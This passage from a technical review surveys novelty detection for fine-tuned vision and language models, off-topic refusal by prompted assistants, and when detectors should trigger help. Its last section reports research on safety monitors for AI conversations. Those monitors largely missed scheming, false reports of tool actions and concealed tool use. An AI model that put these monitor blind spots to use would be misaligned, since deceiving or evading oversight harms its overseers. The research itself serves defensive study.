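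Both tests use new intents from a familiar kind of user, a case where full fine-tuning already helps. They don't show whether LoRA keeps the cues that reveal a new source, and a small number of trainable parameters doesn't guarantee it. If a unit vector $u$ in the output of $W$ carries information about style, the rank-1 update $AB=-uu^\top W$ removes that information completely. Whether training makes such a change depends on the labels.

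LoRA has a practical advantage for a detector like GNOME. Switching off the added matrices restores the original model, so the operator doesn't need to store a second copy of the network, although detection still requires a second pass through it. Adapters and prefixes have the same advantage.

### Adapting CLIP with a few images

Prompt learning adapts CLIP by changing the text that it compares with each image. CoOp does this by replacing the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors, and it leaves both encoders frozen. CoCoOp also adjusts those vectors for each image. Tip-Adapter needs no training. It scores each class by adding the image's similarity to the class name and its similarity to a few stored training images. Tip-Adapter-F does the same but trains the stored image features.

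In *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, Ming and Li (2023) tested all four with 16 labelled images per class. The table shows their results when the ID data is Caltech-101, a varied set of object pictures. The last three columns give the average percentage missed across the usual four OOD collections.

| Method | Task accuracy | MSP | Highest similarity | MCM |
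|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names only | 92.9 | 17.9 | 38.0 | 15.3 |
| Tip-Adapter | 95.0 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 95.7 | 20.1 | 14.8 | 6.1 |
| CoOp | 95.3 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| CoCoOp | 95.0 | 19.1 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

With MCM, every method improved both detection and accuracy. With MSP, which here means the same formula at CLIP's default temperature, CoOp made detection clearly worse. Prompt learning can therefore appear to help or harm detection in the same trained model, depending on the score. One plausible reason is that CoOp's training sharpens the class probabilities at the default temperature, perhaps for novel images too.

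The underlying features changed little. Prompt learning moved ID images a few degrees closer to the nearest class vector and OOD images a few degrees further away. More examples per class reduced misses on Caltech-101 whether images were scored by MCM or by their highest similarity, though MCM already did well with few examples. Accuracy didn't always improve. On Food-101, a set of pictures of dishes, CoOp lowered it from 86.1% to 85.5%.

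CoOp can also learn the wrong thing from its few images. If most pictures of a dog show grass, the vector for "dog" may move towards grass, and a novel picture of a lawn then looks familiar. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoCoOp*, address this by using the backgrounds of the training images as OOD examples:

1. Compare every region of a training image with all the class names.
2. Treat a region as background if the image's correct class is not among its 200 best matches out of 1,000. Call the set of these regions $J$.
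3. Train the prompt to classify the whole image correctly while keeping the class probabilities $p_j$ of each background region as even as possible.

The last step adds an entropy term $H$, which is largest when all classes are equally probable:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CoOp}}-\lambda\,H(p_j),\qquad j\in J,\quad\lambda=0.25$$

The method needs no outside OOD images, and its training takes about 1.4 times as long as CoOp's. The table gives results with ImageNet as the ID data and the same four OOD collections.

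| Method | Images per class | Task accuracy | Missed, MCM | Missed, GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names only | 0 | 67.0 | 42.8 | 35.5 |
| CoOp | 1 | 66.2 | 44.8 | 36.6 |
| LoCoOp | 1 | 66.9 | 40.2 | 33.5 |
| CoOp | 16 | 72.1 | 36.8 | 30.7 |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 71.7 | 34.0 | 28.7 |

With a single image per class, CoOp was worse than no training on both accuracy and detection, while LoCoOp improved detection with almost no loss of accuracy. With 16 images, LoCoOp was 0.4 points less accurate than CoOp. Miyai and colleagues suggest that backgrounds sometimes help to identify the object, so learning to ignore them can reduce accuracy.

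LoCoOp's advantage may be narrower than it looks from the averages. With 16 images and GL-MCM, nearly all of its lead over CoOp came from the two scene collections, SUN and Places. On iNaturalist, it missed slightly more novel images than CoOp did. Training on backgrounds seems to teach the model to reject pictures that look like backgrounds, which doesn't necessarily help it detect unfamiliar objects.

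Fully fine-tuned CLIP models in the same comparison reached about 79.6% task accuracy, eight points above LoCoOp, but missed 42% to 50% of OOD images with three standard scores. How well fully fine-tuned models detect novelty also depends on the labelled data. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that some CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet alone detected novelty worse than the original models, whereas additional fine-tuning on the larger ImageNet-12K improved detection in all five tests without much gain in accuracy. Some of the apparent damage may come from scoring the fine-tuned models with MSP, and the larger dataset may have contained some of the novel classes.

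An operator can also leave CLIP frozen and train only a linear probe. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) trains the probe without human labels, using labels that CLIP assigns from class names. With a very large CLIP model, the probe and the relative Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 97.1% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and 88.4% on ImageNet against NINCO. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the frozen features reached 73.1% and 81.5%, even with human labels. Good detection of close image classes therefore doesn't require changing the encoder.

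### Averaging or constraining the weights

Weight averaging, known as WiSE-FT when applied to models like CLIP, mixes the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

Averaging produces a single model that runs as fast as the original. Tan and colleagues compared it with LoRA and with penalties from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Averaging gave the best balance between accuracy on ID data and on shifted data. This result concerns only accuracy, so it doesn't establish that the averaged model detects novelty well.

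In the two-axis example, averaging would help with both. Averaging the fine-tuned model equally with the original features and a correctly trained head reduces the error on the untrained axis from 21% to 10%. It also raises the squared distance of the novel input from 5.7 to 7.0, still below the original 9. A deep network need not behave this way, since its features don't change in proportion to its weights. Even in the example, averaging only gives results between those of the two models, whereas GNOME did better on average than either of its parts.

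A loss can also target detection directly. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CRoFT*, keep CLIP's encoders frozen and train a linear layer after each one. Besides the classification loss, they minimise the squared gradient of the energy on the $N$ training images, where $z(x_i)$ is the adapted image feature, $e_c$ the adapted text feature of class $c$, and $\theta_l$ the parameters of the added layers:

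$$\mathcal L_e=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\lVert\nabla_{\theta_l}\log\sum_{c=1}^{K}e^{\langle z(x_i),\,e_c\rangle}\Big\rVert^2$$

The method is meant to bring the energy of familiar images close to a minimum, where the gradient is zero. It also generates image features that differ as much as possible from the originals while keeping the correct class, and trains on those to improve accuracy when the style of the images changes.

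Zhu and colleagues report improvements of up to 20% in detecting unseen classes, along with better accuracy on shifted images. The 20% figure comes from the most favourable setting, so the typical gain is probably smaller. The argument for the loss is incomplete. A small gradient on familiar images doesn't guarantee that novel images have higher energy, because a gradient is zero at a maximum as well as at a minimum, so support for the method has to come from its experiments. The method is also designed to classify known classes correctly in new styles, which would be the wrong goal for an operator who wants to reject such inputs.

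### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what kind of novelty the operator expects and whether the original weights are still available. An operator who no longer has them may be able to use another public encoder as the frozen model, since a distance detector needs only features and some ID data. The recommendations for new sources are based mostly on text experiments with RoBERTa and BERT, so anyone using a newer model should test them on held-out data.

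| Expected novelty | Original weights available | Only the adapted model available |
|---|---|---|
| New classes from a familiar source | Fine-tune fully or with LoRA, and compare distance and energy scores; for CLIP with a few labelled images, use prompt learning with MCM or GL-MCM | Score the adapted model directly, and avoid relying on MSP alone |
| Familiar classes from a new source or in a new style | Keep the adapted model for the task and measure distances in the frozen model | Use another frozen encoder for detection; if retraining is possible, add the margin loss |
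| Both, or unknown | Average the rescaled distances from the frozen and adapted models, as GNOME does | Combine the adapted model with another frozen encoder, after testing the pair; if only one model can run, retrain with the margin loss |

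## Do large generative language models recognise unfamiliar text?

Large generative language models detect text from a clearly different source almost perfectly, often without any fine-tuning. They do less well on new topics or requests that resemble familiar ones.

Most of the text detectors so far used BERT or RoBERTa with a classifier on top. Generative models such as LLaMA and GPT learn to predict the next token, so they output a probability for every token in a large vocabulary instead of for each of $K$ classes. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model that summarises news articles and receives a cooking recipe. No list of classes defines this model's task, so ID text is text like the articles it is meant to summarise.

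A detector can use the probability that the model assigns to the text, or the distance between the text's hidden states (the features that the network computes for each token) and those of ID texts. An operator can also ask the model whether the text belongs. Detectors can still use classifier scores by treating next-token prediction as classification over the vocabulary. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) does this, though its aim is to catch false answers in reasoning tasks.

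### Distances between hidden states

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They represented each text by the hidden state of its last token, since only that token has access to the whole text in a next-token model. One of their scores is the cosine distance, which depends on the most similar ID validation text $x_i$:

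$$s_{\cos}(x)=-\max_i\cos(z,z_i)$$

They also computed the Mahalanobis distance, MSP and energy. For MSP and energy, they used the model's output for the first token of each class name, such as "posi" for "positive".

In the far-OOD tests, the ID data were SST-2 film reviews or newsgroup posts, and the OOD texts came from other datasets. In the near-OOD tests, half of the banking or travel intents in CLINC150 were ID and the other half OOD. The table gives results for frozen models as percentages. "Missed" again refers to a threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts.

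| Frozen model | Film reviews, AUROC with MSP | Film reviews, AUROC with cosine | Banking, AUROC with cosine | Banking, missed | Travel, AUROC with cosine | Travel, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 90.5 | 99.0 | 89.1 | 58.7 | 88.7 | 73.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 93.9 | 99.0 | 90.3 | 51.4 | 92.2 | 73.0 |
| LLaMA-30B | 88.1 | 99.1 | 91.0 | 42.4 | 92.8 | 52.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 77.6 | 99.0 | 95.6 | 20.0 | 97.6 | 7.6 |

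Model size made no difference to the far-OOD results with cosine distance, which were already near the maximum. MSP did worse, probably because a frozen model often doesn't respond with a class name. Energy did even worse, with an AUROC of 36.8% for the 7B model on film reviews.

On the near-OOD tests, the largest model missed far fewer requests than the others. Liu and colleagues call this a dramatic surge, but they tested only one model above 30 billion parameters and used two domains from one dataset, so it's hard to tell a sudden jump from ordinary improvement. The much smaller Qwen3 models that Barkley and colleagues tested on CLINC150 improved steadily with size.

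Fine-tuning made a small model detect unfamiliar text as well as the largest frozen one. After Liu and colleagues used LoRA to train the 7B model to write the correct class name after each text, its miss rate fell to 14.7% on banking and 4.9% on travel. The model could also still tell film reviews from other texts, with an AUROC of 99.3%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had often damaged RoBERTa's ability to detect new sources.

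The training objective may explain part of that difference. When the researchers replaced LLaMA's output layer with a new classifier, the distance scores got worse during training on film reviews. Training the model to generate the class name kept them more stable, possibly because the pretrained output layer already assigns sensible probabilities to words like "positive", so training starts with smaller errors and changes the features less. But this comparison used only one in-distribution dataset.

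Cosine distance also works with very little data. With one labelled example per class for fine-tuning and one for validation, it reached about 91% on both near-OOD tests. The Mahalanobis distance stayed at exactly 50%, because one example per class isn't enough to estimate a covariance matrix. Compressing the frozen 7B model by storing its weights as 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers lowered the cosine AUROC on film reviews from 99.0% to 96.0%.

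### Does the spread of the features explain this?

Liu and colleagues attribute cosine's success to isotropy, which means that feature vectors point in many different directions instead of crowding into a narrow cone. They measured the opposite property, anisotropy, as the average cosine similarity between pairs of different texts:

$$A=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\Big|\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\cos(z_i,z_j)\Big|$$

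On CLINC150, the cosine similarity between text embeddings was 0.47 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa-Large. By this measure, RoBERTa's embeddings of different texts are nearly identical, while LLaMA's are not.

The measured difference is real, but it doesn't explain as much as they suggest. A value of 0.47 is still far from 0, the value for directions spread evenly. A narrow cone also doesn't necessarily hurt detection. If every feature vector is the sum of a shared vector $m$ of large length $M$ and a small deviation perpendicular to it, then for two texts with deviations $a$ and $b$

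$$\cos(m+a,\,m+b)\approx1-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2M^2}$$

The cosine similarities are all close to 1, but their order still follows the ordinary distance between the deviations, and AUROC depends only on order. With newsgroup posts as ID data, frozen RoBERTa-Large and frozen LLaMA-7B both had a cosine AUROC of 99.8%.

RoBERTa did worse than LLaMA on other datasets. Its frozen features had a cosine AUROC of 91.9% on film reviews, compared with LLaMA's 99.0%. After fine-tuning on the banking intents, RoBERTa scored 79.3% and LLaMA 96.4%. When the known intent was asking for a bank balance, RoBERTa accepted most requests about bills, while LLaMA usually rejected them. LLaMA-7B has about twenty times as many parameters as RoBERTa and different training data, so the spread of its features is one of several possible reasons for its better results.

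### Why probable text can still be novel

A generative model can also score a text without computing distances, by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the tokens. The resulting likelihood has two serious faults as a measure of familiarity, although it seems like a natural choice.

First, likelihood falls as a text gets longer, because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. A 20-token film review with an average log-probability of −3 per token has a total of −60. A 300-token newsgroup post with a higher average of −2 has a total of −600, so it looks much more novel than the review, even if newsgroup posts are the in-distribution data.

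In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested the raw likelihood from Llama 2 7B with newsgroup posts as ID data and film reviews as OOD data. The AUROC was 0.8%, meaning that the model gave nearly every film review a higher likelihood than nearly every post. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the posts being much longer.

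Perplexity corrects for length, but not for the fact that some text is easy to predict whatever its subject. Repetitive text or a familiar nursery rhyme can have lower perplexity than a real customer's request full of names and amounts. Image models have a similar problem. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

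### Comparing two versions of the model

A better score is the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ are the distributions of OOD and ID texts. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if both distributions are known, no other score detects more OOD texts at the same false alarm rate.

In practice, neither is. Zhang and colleagues approximate $p_{\text{in}}$ with a language model fine-tuned on ID texts, with parameters $\theta'$. For $p_{\text{out}}$ they use the same model before fine-tuning, with parameters $\theta$, because its pretraining covered language in general:

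$$S(x)=\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)},\qquad \log S(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\theta'}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big]$$

A high value indicates that the text is unfamiliar. The method resembles the likelihood ratio used for bacterial DNA, except that the second model in that case was trained on mutated ID sequences. Using the raw likelihood alone amounts to assuming that OOD text is uniformly random, which is a poor description of what people write.

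Two invented sentences show what the ratio cancels. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on customer requests, and the two versions assign these made-up log-probabilities:

| Sentence | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Move £40 from my holiday pot to Oona's account" | −48 | −30 | −18 |
| "Once upon a time there was a little girl" | −12 | −14 | +2 |

The fine-tuned model assigns a higher likelihood to the fairy tale, so raw likelihood ranks it as more familiar than the banking request. The likelihood ratio ranks the two correctly because it isolates the effect of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes the log-probability of a text by $d(x)$, the log ratio of the original to the fine-tuned probability is $-d(x)$. The fairy tale's general fluency contributes to both log-probabilities and cancels. Fine-tuning made the banking request much more probable and the fairy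 tale slightly less so.

Length doesn't cancel completely, because $d(x)$ is still a sum over tokens. If fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each token by 2 in banking requests and by 0.3 in insurance letters, a 9-token request gets a log ratio of −18 and a 100-token letter gets −30, so the letter looks more familiar than the request. Dividing by the number of tokens would remove this bias.

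### Results for the likelihood ratio

The table gives AUROCs in percent from Zhang and colleagues, first for the raw likelihood and then for the ratio. None of these detectors used class labels.

| ID data | OOD data | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | SST-2 film reviews | 0.8 → 100.0 | 0.8 → 99.5 | 0.9 → 100.0 |
| Newsgroup posts | RTE sentence pairs | 6.3 → 100.0 | 7.4 → 99.7 | 7.0 → 100.0 |
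| Newsgroup posts | IMDB film reviews | 75.5 → 100.0 | 76.7 → 99.9 | 77.3 → 100.0 |
| ROSTD requests | Unseen requests | 96.0 → 99.4 | 96.4 → 99.2 | 96.5 → 99.4 |
| SNIPS requests | Two held-out intents | 91.2 → 99.3 | 91.2 → 98.7 | 94.2 → 99.5 |
| CLINC150 requests | Unseen intents | 82.1 → 91.7 | 82.3 → 91.3 | 82.0 → 91.5 |

Length probably helps the ratio in the first two rows, where the ID texts are longer. It can't explain the whole result, because the ratio also worked on IMDB reviews, which are long too.

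CLINC150 was the hardest dataset: the ratio stayed below 92%, while RoBERTa with intent labels and the Mahalanobis distance reached 98.2% in the same comparison. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more when there are many classes, and CLINC150 has 150. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters made almost no difference.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) later tested the ratio on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and got less favourable results in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*. The ratio was again almost perfect on far-OOD texts, but its AUROC on CLINC150 was 86.6% for the smaller model and 84.9% for the larger. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar requests, the two models wrongly flagged 56% and 64% of the legitimate ones, respectively. When one category of AG News was ID and the other three were OOD, the AUROC was 73% to 82%.

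The hidden states contained information about the news topics that the ratio missed. Shaheen and Mendelson used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a small number of active features that people can often interpret. Their detector works in three steps:

1. Average each feature over the tokens of a text, remove features that are active in most text, and keep the ten strongest in each layer.
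2. Count, over the ID texts, how often each feature in one layer occurs together with each feature in the next.
3. Give a new text a high novelty score if its pairs of features are improbable according to these counts.

With the 2B model, this detector reached 88% to 98% on the AG News tests. On CLINC150 it reached only 73.9%, perhaps because the features were too coarse to separate 150 intents. The 9B model did better on CLINC150 but worse on all four news tests. Some errors were defensible. For example, after learning from business news, the detector accepted as familiar a report of Intel's higher profits that the dataset labels as science and technology.

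### Spam and short questions

The ratio relies on novel text being ordinary language, which spam often isn't. On a collection of text messages, Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC of 96.0% from Llama 2 7B's raw likelihood but only 86.6% from the ratio. They point out that spammers misspell words to avoid filters. The original model also predicts such words badly, so both likelihoods are low and their ratio gives little information. On the Enron emails, however, the ratio did better, with 99.1% against 72.1% for raw likelihood.

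When spam examples were available, the researchers fine-tuned the second model on them. The ratio then reached at least 99.4% on all three collections in their main comparison. Fine-tuning on known spam is a form of outlier exposure, so these results give little evidence of how well the ratio would detect unfamiliar kinds of spam.

The ratio can fail on short questions. MetaMath is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to solve maths problems. With maths problems as ID data, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 21.4% for general questions from SQuAD 2.0 and 13.0% for yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, where random guessing would give 50%. This may be because such fine-tuning often trains a model only to predict the answers, which need not make ID questions more probable.

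Zhang and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model answer first and computed the ratio on its answer. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated a percentage of states and answered 30. Such an answer can show that the question was outside the model's domain.

The best way to compute this ratio depended on the model. For MetaMath, using the probability of the answer given the question worked best, with AUROCs of 73.9% and 75.1% on the two question sets. For a legal model, the same version got 39.2% and 13.1%, while the ratio for the answer alone got 90.8% and 88.8%. The ratio for the answer alone also stayed above chance for MetaMath, at 63.8% and 61.4%, so it seems the safest choice for an operator with no OOD questions to test on.

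### Asking the model

Prompting doesn't require access to hidden states or probabilities, so it also works with models available only through an online service. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, a list of known intents and told it to return the right one or "unknown".

ChatGPT did poorly at detecting OOD requests when its list of intents was long. It detected 58% of them with a quarter of the CLINC150 intents on the list, and 33% with three quarters. UniNL, a detector based on a fine-tuned model, detected 77% and 84% in the same two settings. In a test with all 150 intents, ChatGPT also answered with an intent that wasn't on the list in 8.5% of cases.

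Giving ChatGPT examples of the known intents helped it catch OOD requests, but more examples weren't always better. With five known intents, five examples of each raised the share of OOD requests caught from 73% to 89%. With 40 known intents, one example of each raised the share from 32% to 46%, but with five examples of each it was only 33%, even though ChatGPT classified the known requests more accurately.

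Later models did better on broader categories. In *AD-LLM*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024) asked three models to give each text a numerical anomaly score on five datasets, each with one category set aside as the anomaly. The prompt named either the normal categories alone or the anomaly as well. The table shows each model's AUROC averaged over the five datasets.

| Model | Normal names only | Normal and anomaly names |
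|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | 95.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.7 | 97.3 |

Given only the names of the normal categories, GPT-4o beat the best of 18 detectors trained on normal texts on two of five datasets, and DeepSeek-V3 did so on one. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that both models consistently outperform such detectors is therefore too generous when the anomaly is unknown. Choosing the best detector after the test favours the trained methods, but naming the anomaly still helped the language models substantially. CLIP showed the same pattern with images.

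In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in a more realistic setting. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler, telling each to refuse requests outside its role. The off-topic requests were 3,351 factual exam questions. The table gives results for English, in percent.

| Model | In-scope requests accepted | Exam questions refused |
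|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 25.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7 | 94.2 |

The largest models did well, but refusal depends on more than recognition, because a model may recognise that an exam question has nothing to do with banking and answer it anyway. Llama 3.3 70B probably did this often, since adding a reminder to follow the original instructions after each request raised its refusals from 69.7% to 98.4% and barely changed its acceptance of legitimate requests. The same reminder made Gemma 3 27B reject most legitimate requests, so it isn't a general solution. Many models also refused far fewer off-topic questions when the researchers reworded the questions to look relevant.

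Model size and step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects within the Qwen3 family. The 8B model refused 99.0% of the exam questions, while the 30B model refused 81.9%. Turning on reasoning raised the 30B model's refusals to 99.5% but lowered the 32B model's from 96.5% to 37.9%. Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models easier to lead off topic, which holds on average in their tests but not for every model.

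### How far behind the frontier are these tests?

The largest model with public results for detectors that use hidden states or likelihoods appears to be LLaMA-65B, tested in 2023. The later studies of the likelihood ratio used models of at most 13 billion parameters. Outsiders generally can't obtain the hidden states of closed models, but access isn't the only obstacle to larger tests, since researchers can download much larger models such as Qwen3 235B.

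Prompted tests are more current and cover GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which were among the leading models of 2025. But *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026. The public evidence on prompting is therefore about a year behind the newest models, for which comparable results do not seem to be available.

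The 2025 tests are also fairly easy, because exam questions look nothing like requests to a bank. The harder prompted test, which had dozens of similar intents, used GPT-3.5. Current models may not fail in the same way, but good results on exam questions don't show whether they would notice a request that falls just outside a long list of known ones.

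## Can such a detector decide when a system should stop and ask for help?

A novelty score can trigger a request for help, but it works poorly as the only trigger. Most alarms are false when novel inputs are rare, and a pretrained model often handles a novel input well without help.

An operator turns the score into a decision by using ID inputs that were not used to fit the detector to set a threshold. The threshold could be the score that only 5% of those inputs exceed. When a new input scores above the threshold, the system abstains, asks a question, or passes the case to a person or a stronger model.

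The check can be fast. Barkley and colleagues' ReSCOPED detector adds about 5.4 milliseconds before the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 starts answering.

### When novelty is rare

The threshold fixes the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common novel inputs are. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs is novel, and the detector has recall $r$ (the share of novel inputs it catches) and false alarm rate $f$, then

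$$P(\text{novel}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and the detector has 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are novel and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar inputs, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct.

The table shows the effect of lowering the false alarm rate while keeping recall at 95%. The last column gives the AUROC needed to reach each false alarm rate, assuming both groups' scores are Gaussian with equal variance.

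| False alarm rate | Alarms per 100,000 inputs | Correct alarms | AUROC required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,090 | 1.9% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 1,094 | 8.7% | 99.75% |
| 0.1% | 195 | 49% | 99.96% |

Few of the near-OOD results in earlier sections come close to even the first row. Still, checking every alarm may be worthwhile when only 1.9% of alarms come from novel inputs. If a reviewer can prevent all the harm from a novel input, checking pays off when that harm costs more than about 54 times as much as a review.

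The more often a system checks its inputs, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm during a task. A robot that checks its camera images 200 times during a task, with a 1% false alarm rate at each check, would raise at least one false alarm in 87% of ordinary runs if the checks were independent. Successive images resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but the threshold should still be set to limit false alarms over a whole run.

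Conformal prediction is one way to choose the score at which a detector raises an alarm. In a simple version, the operator records the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and uses the 95th lowest of these values as the threshold. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm, if it comes from the same distribution as the others. *SAFE* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set thresholds for a robot failure detector, whose alarms either stop the task or lead a human to take over. The guarantee covers only false alarms under familiar conditions, so the detector could still miss failures.

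### Novel inputs that need no help

A detector may correctly flag an input as novel even when the system doesn't need help with it. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC news articles, then gave it news from other publishers, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. Their novelty score, a version of the relative Mahalanobis distance, was a text's distance from the ID data minus its distance from general web text, computed using the features of the summary the model had written.

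People also rated the quality of 100 summaries from each of four datasets. The table gives the average ratings, rescaled so that the best possible rating is 1, and the AUROC for separating each dataset from the BBC articles.

| Source of the text | AUROC, novelty score | AUROC, perplexity | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC (ID) | – | – | 0.698 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 95.8% | 42.4% | 0.624 |
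| Reddit stories | 99.8% | 90.9% | 0.450 |
| Chat dialogues | 99.8% | 85.1% | 0.376 |

The novelty score separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles almost as well as it separated chats, but the summaries of those articles were nearly as good as the BBC ones. If the model answers equal numbers of requests from all four sources, the average rating is 0.537. Refusing the Reddit stories and chats raises it to 0.661. Refusing the CNN and Daily Mail articles too raises it only to 0.698, while halving the number of requests that the model answers. (Some of those articles did need help, because the model sometimes wrote "All images are copyrighted" as the whole summary of a CNN article.)

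A translation model trained on one English-French collection did better on legal texts from another source than on held-out text from its own collection, scoring 0.781 against 0.674 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. No detector identified the legal texts as novel, but these misses would have done no harm, given the model's higher score on them. The detectors' AUROCs were at most 51%, perhaps because the legal texts shared much of their vocabulary with the training data.

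A model can also fail on familiar inputs, and novelty scores are little use for finding those failures. Among the BBC articles, low perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.256 with human ratings, while low novelty had only 0.053. Across all four datasets, novelty had the higher correlation, 0.385 compared with 0.300 for perplexity. Perplexity was least useful on the chats, where its correlation was 0.068.

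Ren and colleagues therefore added each text's percentile rank for perplexity to its percentile rank for novelty. This raised the correlation across all four datasets to 0.415. They then used the combined score for what they call selective generation, in which the system refuses the requests with the worst scores and answers the rest. At almost every refusal rate, the remaining outputs were better on average than with either score alone, in both summarisation and translation. The system refused Reddit stories and chats first, and it kept nearly all the news articles until it was refusing more than 30% of requests.

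The individual scores performed less consistently. Novelty alone beat perplexity alone at almost every refusal rate for summaries, but for translations it did so only when the system refused more than about 65% of requests. Three quarters of the rated summaries were also for OOD texts. In a system that rarely receives such texts, most bad answers would come from familiar inputs, so perplexity would probably be more useful than novelty.

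### Unforeseen safety failures

A safety monitor reads an AI system's conversations and flags the unsafe ones, usually with a classifier trained on known kinds of failure. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether novelty scores help such a monitor catch kinds of failure missing from its training data. They trained classifiers on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven other kinds of failure, including extreme flattery, scheming and insecure code.

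The combined score is a weighted sum:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{classifier}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the largest one that doesn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so choosing it requires no examples of the new failures. The threshold allows false alarms on 1% of harmless in-distribution conversations.

With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised average recall on the seven new kinds of failure from 38.8% to 44.8%. Adding perplexity as well raised it to 45.7%. An ensemble of five classifiers reached only 37.1%, because its members mostly made the same mistakes. (An appendix gives 43.1% instead of 44.8% for the Mahalanobis combination, so the gain may be closer to four points than six.)

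An operator could get much the same improvement by accepting more false alarms. The classifier alone caught 44.1% of the new failures at a 2% false alarm rate. If 1 conversation in 1,000 contained such a failure and the rest were ordinary, adding the Mahalanobis distance at a 1% false alarm rate would raise the share of alarms that were correct only from 3.7% to 4.3%.

More varied training data helped more in some cases. When Feng and colleagues trained the classifier on six of the seven new kinds of failure and tested it on the one left out, recall averaged about 52% across the seven tests. Some of this gain came from similarities between the test sets, two of which involve deception about software tools. Recall on insecure code was still only 1.9%.

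The next table gives average recall in percent for six models at the 1% threshold.

| Model | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.3 | 34.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 32.0 | 38.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 36.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 29.5 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
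| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 40.4 | 43.0 | 40.8 |

Recall rose steadily with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, though the smallest Qwen2.5 model with both novelty scores did slightly better than the largest without them. In the Gemma family, the combined monitors did worse at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings. The table is evidence that scale helps, but not that it always does.

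With each of the six models, no monitor caught more than 15% of any of three kinds of failure: insecure code, false claims about what a tool had done, and concealed use of tools. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the 9-billion-parameter classifier raised recall on insecure code from 0% to 1.8%. Perplexity is particularly weak here because it is averaged over a whole conversation, so a few surprising words in an otherwise ordinary exchange barely change it.

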